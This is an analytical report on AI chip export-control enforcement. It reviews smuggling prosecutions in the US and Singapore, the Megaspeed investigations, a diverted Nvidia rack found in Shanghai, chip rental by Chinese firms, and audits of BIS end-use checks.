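Prosecutors allege that this was false and that English was working with Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and Matthew Kelly of New York to send the servers to China through Thailand. The case depends heavily on messages from a group chat called "GPU Partnership." In June 2023, Kelly warned that the seller wanted more information about English's company, including its customers and revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to remove the reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention.

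In one message, English also asked his partners to confirm that nothing illegal was going on and added that he would "want that in writing." He was worried about losing his relationship with the seller. An assurance from his alleged co-conspirators would have been weak evidence that the business was legal, but he evidently thought it might protect him.

In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million toward the order. That month, in an email exchange about an upcoming compliance review, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread.

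The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the money, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. English placed another order in April 2024 and signed an "End User Certification" naming a different Thai company as the end user, but that deal also failed.

An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the case showed "our due diligence process works well." It worked here because someone looked beyond the signed certificate and tried to find the customer. But the seller became suspicious partly because English made a mistake. A more careful smuggler would have kept Zheng off the email thread and had someone in Thailand ready to reply.

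Accounts differ on how the authorities learned of the scheme. CRN, which obtained the court document, reports that BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of English's correspondence with Zheng and others. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro alerted law enforcement. Both may have happened. Charges came only two years later, after border officers at Newark airport searched Kelly's phone in February 2026 and found the group chat. Officers arrested Zheng on March 22, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The allegations against all three remain unproved.

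CRN also used the model number on a purchase order to identify the seller as probably Super Micro. If so, the company's checks stopped an outsider's $170 million order while, according to prosecutors, a much larger scheme was starting with a co-founder's help. The outsider couldn't pressure the compliance staff to lift a hold. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a company's checks are much less effective when the pressure to approve a sale comes from its own leaders.

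### Resellers and front companies

In a more recent American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the reseller EarthMade Computer, near Los Angeles on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment. Prosecutors allege that Lui bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and supplied false documents that named permitted end users and destinations. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

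Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). The payments should have raised questions for anyone who could see them, because shipping companies move goods for other people and don't usually buy AI servers by the hundred. But as with Hsu, the payments went to the middleman, so the company that made the servers may never have known about them.

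Prosecutors in Florida alleged that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li set up a fake realty company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China through Thailand, Fortune reported. A real-estate business has no obvious need for data-center chips, so a seller who checked even briefly what the company did would have had reason to ask more questions.

### Charges in Singapore and an investigation in Malaysia

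In Singapore, the alleged crime is the lie to the supplier. Police began investigating after an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were being sent to Malaysia, and possibly on to somewhere else. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026. In July 2026 they charged four companies and brought further charges against the individuals.

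Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that three of the companies form the Aperia Group. Prosecutors say the group's chief executive Alan Wei Zhaolun, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon Guo Jie conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus. The three executives allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers.

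Li Ming allegedly controlled the fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life. He is accused of telling Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. A leasing business is a useful cover story because it explains why a company with no AI work of its own would want so many servers.

The police also froze a bungalow worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Lim and Woon each face a charge of receiving about S$1.2 million, part of which prosecutors say came from the crime.

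On November 13, 2026, prosecutors also charged two companies that received the servers from Aperia, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, along with Shi Bingzhe, who helped run both. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, an average of about 22 servers each. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the transactions to between May 2024 and February 2025.

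CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) explains that Shi's 41 charges concern money laundering, though some reports describe them as fraud. Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) puts the total at five people and six companies.

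The Singapore charges matter for self-certification because American penalties often can't reach a small foreign buyer, but the buyer's own government can use fraud and money-laundering laws if it is willing to. Money-laundering charges also put the next buyer at legal risk, even if that buyer never signed anything for Dell or Super Micro. The defendants have not been convicted, so it is not yet clear how well this approach works.

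In November 2026, Malaysia opened an investigation into whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had re-exported AI hardware, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### How the schemes failed or came to light

The table sorts the cases by what allegedly went wrong with the certificate and by what exposed the scheme.

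| Case | Type of failure | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Liaw | Buyer lied and insiders at the seller helped; staged goods for inspectors | Not explained in the announcement of the charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Buyer lied about American and Thai end users | BIS detained a shipment in Atlanta; agents later received information about a warehouse |
| The $170 million order | Middleman lied, but the seller and chipmaker grew suspicious and the sale failed | Anonymous tip to BIS; by one account, also a report from the companies |
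| Lui (EarthMade) | Reseller supplied false end users and destinations | Unclear |
| Tampa realty company | Front company hid the real buyer | Unclear |
| Singapore | Buyers lied to three suppliers about the end user | Anonymous tip |

In every case where the means of discovery is known, information from outside the sales paperwork played a part. In two of them, an anonymous person wrote to the authorities. The seller's own checks are known to have stopped the goods only in the case of the $170 million order, where the seller looked for the customer as well as reading the certificate.

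The signed statements still had some value to prosecutors after the schemes collapsed. In the Georgia case, prosecutors can compare English's certification with what he and his partners wrote to each other at the time. In Singapore, prosecutors there can base a fraud charge on the buyers' claims about the end user.

### What prosecutions cannot show

Court cases are a poor guide to how often certificates are false, because they include only the schemes that somebody caught. Given the six known schemes, the total would be about 12 if the authorities catch one in two, but about 300 if they catch one in 50. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, raised the same problem when he asked of Operation Gatekeeper, "how many more like them are there?" Prosecutors also don't report how many certificates were true, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their cases.

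Schemes that come to light may also differ from those that don't, because a tip is more likely when more people know about the scheme. If each participant had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a group of three would have about a 6% chance of exposure, while a group of 30, roughly the size of Gong's group chat, would have about a 45% chance. The cases probably overrepresent large, less discreet schemes.

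Criminal cases also provide little evidence about careless sellers. Prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so a seller who just didn't check carefully is difficult to convict. None of the server makers in these cases is a defendant, but that doesn't show whether their checks were adequate, because a court can convict a smuggler without deciding how carefully the seller checked.

Prosecutions understate how often certificates and checks work, as well as how often they fail. When a dishonest buyer gives up because a seller asks a hard question, there is usually no shipment to seize and often nobody to charge. The $170 million case is unusual because prosecutors pursued people who never got the servers. Sellers have probably refused other orders, and some would-be smugglers may never have ordered because they didn't want to sign a false statement.

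The cases are also old by the time they become public. English and his alleged partners began planning in May 2023, almost three years before their arrests, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023. All the conduct with known dates predates the due-diligence duty BIS introduced in November 2026, so these prosecutions can't show whether sellers now check their customers more carefully.

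## Investigations of resellers and cloud companies in Southeast Asia

Several governments are still investigating companies in Southeast Asia that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some of them on to China. The facts are less settled than in the criminal cases, because prosecutors haven't charged the largest of these companies and the parties contradict one another. But the investigations are evidence of what happens when sellers and officials try to check a buyer's statements after delivery. They have also drawn attention to a separate problem, which is that Chinese companies rent chips over the internet while the chips stay where the buyer said they would.

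### What Megaspeed bought and declared

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was for years one of Nvidia's bigger customers. From June 2024 to February 2026, the company bought Nvidia-based equipment worth at least $4.8 billion, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which cites trade records. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its purchases since 2023 at $4.6–4.8 billion, for more than 136,000 chips.

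Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They suspect the companies of making false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The companies exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations in Singapore. The ministry doesn't quote the declarations or say how many servers they covered.

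Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police have to show that someone broke Singapore law by lying. The ministry explains that police "could not rely solely on declarations made by the companies in Singapore." They also needed records from the servers' countries of origin and final destination. The seller has a record of what the buyer told it, but the evidence of where the servers went is in Malaysia or beyond.

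Police have struggled to get this evidence. They asked for information about Supermicro, which supplied servers, but the ministry says the company gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised the problem with US authorities in July 2025 and has repeated its request several times since September 2025, with little result. Six other people under investigation have stayed out of Singapore since the case began.

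In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offense over the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. The decision about Huang's responsibility doesn't settle whether the declarations were true. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the investigation of Megaspeed would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

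Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed's local subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, later left the country. The ministry also said it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysian authorities have separately seized 30 servers. At eight chips per server, these would hold 240 chips, a small fraction of what Megaspeed bought.

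### Inspections of Megaspeed

The US Commerce Department opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.

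Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the check took place on June 24 and was voluntary. It also says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through the check, although its own police had been investigating the company for four months. Neither government has said in these statements what the inspectors found or how many chips they saw.

Nvidia also tried to inspect the hardware, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Megaspeed resisted when Nvidia asked to examine certain units, and some of the equipment was still in boxes, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped shipments, and Jensen Huang said he learned of the decision afterward.

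A buyer who chooses which closed boxes an inspector opens can control the result of the inspection. Suppose 200 of 1,000 boxes contain no AI server. An inspector who opens 20 boxes at random has only about a 1% chance of opening none of those 200. If the buyer chooses the 20 boxes, the inspector will probably find a server in every one.

Resistance is also stronger evidence than a signature, but it isn't proof. An honest company might refuse because it has promised its customers confidentiality, or because it doesn't want anyone handling expensive machines it hasn't installed yet. If 60% of diverters and 10% of honest buyers resisted, the likelihood ratio would be 6. For a buyer with a 10% chance of being a diverter, resistance would raise that chance to 40%.

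*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's year-long reporting on the case. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found.

Bloomberg's later reporting casts doubt on these checks in several ways:

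- Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators. Two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- Nvidia's count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low.
- According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments. The chips were worth about $787 million.

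The undercount may be the most important of these. If the inspectors' list omits 50,000 chips, inspectors can find every machine on it and report that nothing is missing, and testing a larger sample from the same list won't reveal the omission. If the total of 136,000 chips is right, Nvidia's count left out more than a third of them, though the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same period.

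The 50,000 chips are a gap in Nvidia's records, and nobody has shown that all of them, or any particular share, went to China. Some may be in a Malaysian or Indonesian data center that Nvidia didn't know about. There is no reliable public count of how many of Megaspeed's chips are still where the company said they would be.

The November imports are also hard to explain. Nvidia says the ban is still in place, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. But 17,544 chips would fill more than 240 of Nvidia's largest racks, which seems like too many to be spare parts. Server makers that had already bought chips from Nvidia may have supplied them. In that case, Nvidia would have relied on companies further down the supply chain to enforce its ban, and it had already undercounted what those companies sold.

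### Why Nvidia stopped selling

There are at least three accounts of why Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told senators the reason was resistance to inspections. Teter had reportedly told a White House official in the summer of 2026 that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. According to the departments' timeline, the decision came a month after investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records.

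All three may have played a part, but they imply different things about self-certification. If Nvidia acted mainly because of resistance to an inspection, a seller's own checks worked, though only after billions of dollars in sales. If it acted mainly because of the request for records, it did so because the government was already investigating.

Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Jensen Huang could not immediately tell senators whether Nvidia had passed on its concerns to Commerce in June 2025. If Nvidia refuses a buyer it no longer trusts and other suppliers don't hear about it, the buyer can give them the same signed statement, which they have no reason to doubt.

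*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the investigation stalled after the lawyer, Teter, intervened. According to YAC News, Commerce investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, weeks after Teter phoned Kessler. YAC News cautions that this sequence does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book," and Nvidia says Teter called to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

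The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pushed for the listing, said that Commerce still had to explain the delay. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) says the listing may leave a gap for less powerful hardware.

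### Megaspeed's account

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports the company's claim that it cooperated. That may be consistent with Jensen Huang's testimony, because a company can let government agents in and still refuse to open boxes for a supplier. The BIS check was voluntary, and Alice Huang attended it. Megaspeed has confirmed that she left the company two months later, in August 2025.

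On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed chief executive Tan Yong Pong announced that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of the company's chips and "independently verify" its compliance with export controls (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

A census would address the right question, since the dispute is largely about how many chips Megaspeed has and where they are. It would carry more weight than another signed statement because the law firm has a reputation to lose. But Megaspeed chose and hired the firm, and lawyers normally owe their clients confidentiality, so Megaspeed may be able to decide whether anyone else sees the results. The census would also need purchase records from Nvidia and the server makers, because relying only on Megaspeed's own books could repeat the mistake in Nvidia's count. A census in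 late 2026 can find the chips present at that time, but it can't easily establish whether they were somewhere else a year earlier.

### The rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang had installed an Nvidia system that US rules bar from China. The system, a GB300 NVL72, is a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips that work as one machine. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents.

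Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, looked up the numbers. Three days later its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said they matched equipment that Gigabyte had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that Gigabyte did not name the customer, declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

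Like many sellers, Gigabyte required customers to give written assurances that they would not divert servers, so the Malaysian customer had presumably given one for this rack. The company describes the rack as a licensed sample in Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). BIS was not requiring licenses for ordinary sales to Malaysia at the time, so the license may have been Taiwanese. If the Chinese documents are accurate, an official approval and a signed assurance did not keep the rack in Malaysia.

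The documents came from the financing of the data center. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that they list the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and that a separate record lists an older GB200 server at the same site. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment, much of it at that data center, to raise money.

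Loan records are better evidence of a server's location than an end-use statement. A buyer who wants to divert a server has a reason to lie to the seller about where it is, but a buyer who pledges the same server as collateral has to describe something the lender could find and seize. A company may therefore give a false location to the server maker and the true one to a bank, and investigators can catch the lie by comparing the two documents.

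The manufacturer records each machine's serial number and which customer bought it. If someone later finds the machine, the manufacturer can name the first buyer, and can contradict a buyer who claims never to have had it. In this case, the search took Gigabyte only a few days.

But the number doesn't show who moved the rack, when they moved it, or how many companies owned it on the way. The Malaysian customer might have shipped it to China or sold it to someone else who did. A number in a document also doesn't prove that the machine is in the building, since a borrower could list equipment it doesn't have. Even a number on a machine isn't conclusive, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. To be certain the machine is there, an inspector would have to read the number from the chip's own electronics inside the Shanghai data center, which US officials can't enter without Chinese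 permission.

The rack's serial number also did not stop it from leaving Malaysia, because nobody was required to check the number again after delivery. Gigabyte had the sales record for about a year but learned of the problem from a news report. By then it had probably sent the same customer more equipment, in small quantities. Gigabyte said that US officials and Taiwanese prosecutors had not contacted it, and that it would stop shipments if it found that the customer had broken their agreement.

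Earlier checks might have caught the diversion sooner. If Gigabyte had asked for a photograph of the rack and its serial number every month, the customer would have had to fake the photographs or keep the rack in place. Faking them would be easy for one rack but harder for thousands of servers, and Gigabyte would still be relying mostly on evidence supplied by the customer.

### What Nvidia says about its own compliance

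At the December hearing, Jensen Huang testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

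These statements can all be true, because a seller often breaks no rule if it didn't know its customer was lying. A seller's full compliance is therefore weak evidence that its chips stay where they should.

The official's remark describes only the evidence the department had in early December, while its investigation of Megaspeed was still open. The department had also sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about Megaspeed and the alleged Super Micro scheme, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

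Senators from both parties were unconvinced in their opening statements, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that "at the core is the issue of trust," and asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology without perpetual oversight. He told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China, and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk.

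Scott's question applies to any seller. Proving Warren's accusation against Nvidia would require evidence of what the company's executives knew and when, which the subpoenas may produce.

Nvidia has also reportedly halted shipments to four countries. A halt does not depend on what buyers certify, so a dishonest buyer can't get around it by lying more convincingly. But it cuts off honest data centers along with smugglers. It is a sensible step for a seller that can't tell them apart, even though it gives up legitimate sales.

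### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company can open an account with a data center in Malaysia or Singapore, send its data over the internet and train a model there without moving a chip across a border. Scott told the hearing that the committee had seen reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Most of this was legal until the November 2026 rule, which requires exporters to get a license to supply a data center they know will sell more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese customers. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts.

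The threshold applies to each data center, or group of linked data centers, not to each customer. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 400 chips from one company and 400 from another, each rated at 21,000 TPP. Each company supplies 8.4 million TPP and, if it has no other Chinese customers, can truthfully certify that it is below the limit, but the developer has 16.8 million TPP in total. Splitting its work between two sites would lose some efficiency, but the developer could train separate models or run finished ones without much trouble.

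Under these rules, a cloud company mainly states who owns its customers and how much computing power they use. Sellers can ask for more. Gigabyte, for example, says it told its customers not to rent any computing power to Chinese-backed entities, which was stricter than American law when it shipped the rack. But Gigabyte hasn't described any way of checking whether they complied.

A company's promise about who uses a server is harder to check than its promise about where the server is. An inspector who visits a data center will find every server in place, with the right serial number, whether the person using it is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Customs can't stop remote use because no shipment crosses a border. The cloud company that signed the statement also keeps nearly all the evidence, which consists of contracts, payments and login records.

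The promise must also stay true for longer. A seller can check a buyer once before a delivery, but a data center may take on new customers every week, and an existing customer may acquire a Chinese parent. A customer can also sublet its chips. For example, a Singaporean-owned start-up in Singapore could rent 300 chips and give the passwords to a developer in Shenzhen. An ownership check would not reveal this, so the cloud company would also need to ask who was using the account and look for signs that the answer was false, such as payments from China, but these signs are easy to hide from a company that does not want to find them.

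There is much less public reporting on how well cloud companies keep these promises than on smuggled servers. Reports of Chinese developers using chips in Southeast Asia don't show that anyone lied, because most of that use was lawful at the time. An investigator would need both the cloud company's statement and its customer records to find a broken promise, and neither is usually public. The November rule creates many more such statements, but it is only weeks old.

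Sellers also have less power over a cloud company once it has its chips. Gigabyte can refuse to send more servers to a customer that rents them to prohibited users, but it can't take back the ones already running. A company that plans to keep expanding has a good reason to keep its word, because it needs new chips, spare parts and software updates, but that reason is much weaker if the company bought everything it needed before anyone questioned it.

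## What government end-use checks find

American and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025 to carry out an end-use check, in which US officials go to a foreign buyer's premises to see whether the buyer and the goods match the paperwork. BIS does more than a thousand of these checks a year and rates each one. They are the closest thing it has to a routine test of whether buyers' statements are true.

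Officials review license applications mostly on paper. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), a licensing officer compares the stated end use with how industry normally uses the product and checks the end user against the government's screening lists. The office sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for exports to China between October 2017 and September 2022, and found no approvals that broke the regulations. But a front company that is on no list and claims an ordinary commercial use could pass this review, because officials don't have to visit it.

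### How a check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, divides the process into five steps:

1. A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes a check to a supervisor.
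2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually stationed at a US embassy or consulate, works with the embassy and the host government to schedule the visit.
3. The officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence, such as photographs and documents.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
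5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the buyer to an internal watch list, which flags the buyer's future license applications for closer screening.

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the rules. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion or an unauthorized use, and BIS should then open a preliminary investigation. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or because the officer could not find the company or work out what had happened to the goods. The specialist can then nominate the buyer for the Unverified List, a published list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

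Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the license, the export declaration, the invoice and other shipping documents from the exporter. The officer can use these to identify which goods should be in the building, but BIS does not require specialists to obtain the documents.

BIS arranges visits in advance because American officials can't enter a warehouse in another country without permission. But the notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

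The timing of a check also limits what the officer can find. Before shipment, an officer can confirm that a company exists and has the space and electricity for the servers it wants, but there are no servers to count yet. The officer can count them after shipment, but by then a diverter may have sold them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does almost all of its end-use checks after shipment. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, done before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check.

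Under a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an officer can now visit a data center in Malaysia before BIS decides whether to allow AI servers to be shipped there. Such visits depend on BIS having enough officers.

The annual report does not break down the 1,840 checks by rating or product, so it gives no count of checks on AI servers or data centers. The public evidence on such checks comes from individual cases such as Megaspeed and Super Micro.

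### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The most detailed figures on checks in China come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, the United States recorded 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS approved post-shipment verifications for 642 of them, a rate of 0.0069%, or about one in 14,600. The rate was lowest in 2022, at about one in 33,000, and highest in 2023, at about one in 8,000. The audit accurately describes coverage as "less than 1 percent," but the rate was almost 150 times lower than 1 percent.

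These rates understate how much of the relevant trade BIS checked, because the 9.35 million figure counts all exports, and most American exports are not controlled goods. If one export in 100 had been worth checking, BIS would have checked about one in 146 of those, or about one in 15 if only one export in 1,000 had been worth checking. The auditors did not estimate how many of the exports were sensitive.

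BIS approved 17,801 license applications for China over five years, or about 3,560 a year. The 642 verifications come to about 128 a year, or 36 for every 1,000 approvals. This comparison is rough because the two periods overlap only partly, one license can cover many shipments, and BIS also checks goods that did not need a license. But it is probably more useful than a comparison with all exports, which include goods such as soybeans. It still implies that most Chinese buyers of controlled goods could expect never to receive a visit.

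The auditors focused mainly on what happened after BIS approved a check. They found 99 of the 642 still open in BIS's case-management system, some for years. BIS had never carried out 23 of these checks, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million in total. At BIS's request, the public version of the audit does not identify the goods.

For most of the other 76, an officer had visited the buyer, but the specialist had yet to rate the check and send it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows 10 days for this if the result is favorable and five if it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In 13 cases the result was unfavorable or unverified, but the specialist had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. In five, nobody had opened the preliminary investigation that should have followed.

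A buyer that failed a check could therefore apply for another license without the extra screening that the failure should have triggered. BIS officials did not know about the overdue checks until the auditors pointed them out. A supervisor blamed this partly on the case-management system, which can't alert anyone to an unfinished check, so managers have to look up each one separately. BIS intends to overhaul its computer systems but has no plans to add alerts.

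BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which called for closer monitoring of checks and regular reports to the head of enforcement. It objected to their conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China and Hong Kong, arguing that they had looked at only one part of its work. The auditors replied that end-use checks are BIS's main way to verify that exported goods have not been diverted.

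BIS agents and customs officers also stop goods on their way out of the country, as they did with Hsu's boards in Atlanta. In fiscal year 2025, BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures. But these stops mostly help before the goods leave. Once a server has reached a warehouse abroad, BIS has few ways to confirm the buyer's statement without sending someone to check.

### Checks related to Russia and Belarus

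The May 2026 audit is more useful for judging certificates because it includes the ratings. It covers 676 checks that BIS classed as mainly related to Russia or Belarus, out of 2,988 worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was already refusing licenses to send sensitive goods to either country, so specialists looked for shipments to other places that buyers might forward to Russia or Belarus. Chip smuggling through Southeast Asia poses much the same problem.

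| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

BIS almost tripled the number of checks in 2023, and the share of unfavorable ratings rose from 1% to 7%. Specialists may have become better at picking suspicious shipments, or more buyers may have been diverting goods as the war went on, and the ratings alone don't show which.

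The audit gives some reason to doubt that the checks were consistently well chosen. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose them. Most did not mention using BIS's guide to which transactions count as high-risk, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. None did a formal risk assessment, and they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices.

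The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using filters and spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack." Some new employees lacked the clearance to search certain databases and worked from spreadsheets colleagues had prepared.

The auditors examined the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in BIS's main system. When asked, the specialists supplied more documents for 79 of these. For seven, they could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's report of the visit.

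Missing evidence affects the ratings because the supervisor who makes the final decision has usually not seen the site. Supervisors relied on the officer's trip report, and specialists sometimes left out the photographs, emails and shipping documents that could have supported or contradicted it. If a photograph showed the wrong model of server, for example, a supervisor who received only the trip report might never find out.

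The 157 files included every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which the auditors chose using their own judgment. The auditors looked for supporting documents and did not revisit the buyers. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about how often a favorable rating was wrong, which a seller relying on a buyer's clean record would most want to know.

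BIS was also slow to act on bad results. Specialists had not linked seven of the 38 unfavorable checks to a preliminary investigation. BIS officials told the auditors that buyers in unverified checks should go on the watch list within days, but specialists listed them promptly in only 26 of 94 cases. They took more than a year in 23 cases, including 706 days in one, and never listed the buyer in 15. They added 19 of the buyers only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed a heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions.

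Some of these problems dated back to at least 2020, when the same office found that specialists used different methods to choose checks and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data into the system.

Information about a buyer can also fail to reach the officials who review its next application. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review many BIS license applications, and BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign companies could help them. But *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that few staff at Defense and Energy could open the classified site where BIS keeps these reports. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed.

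### BIS's objections and the auditors' reply

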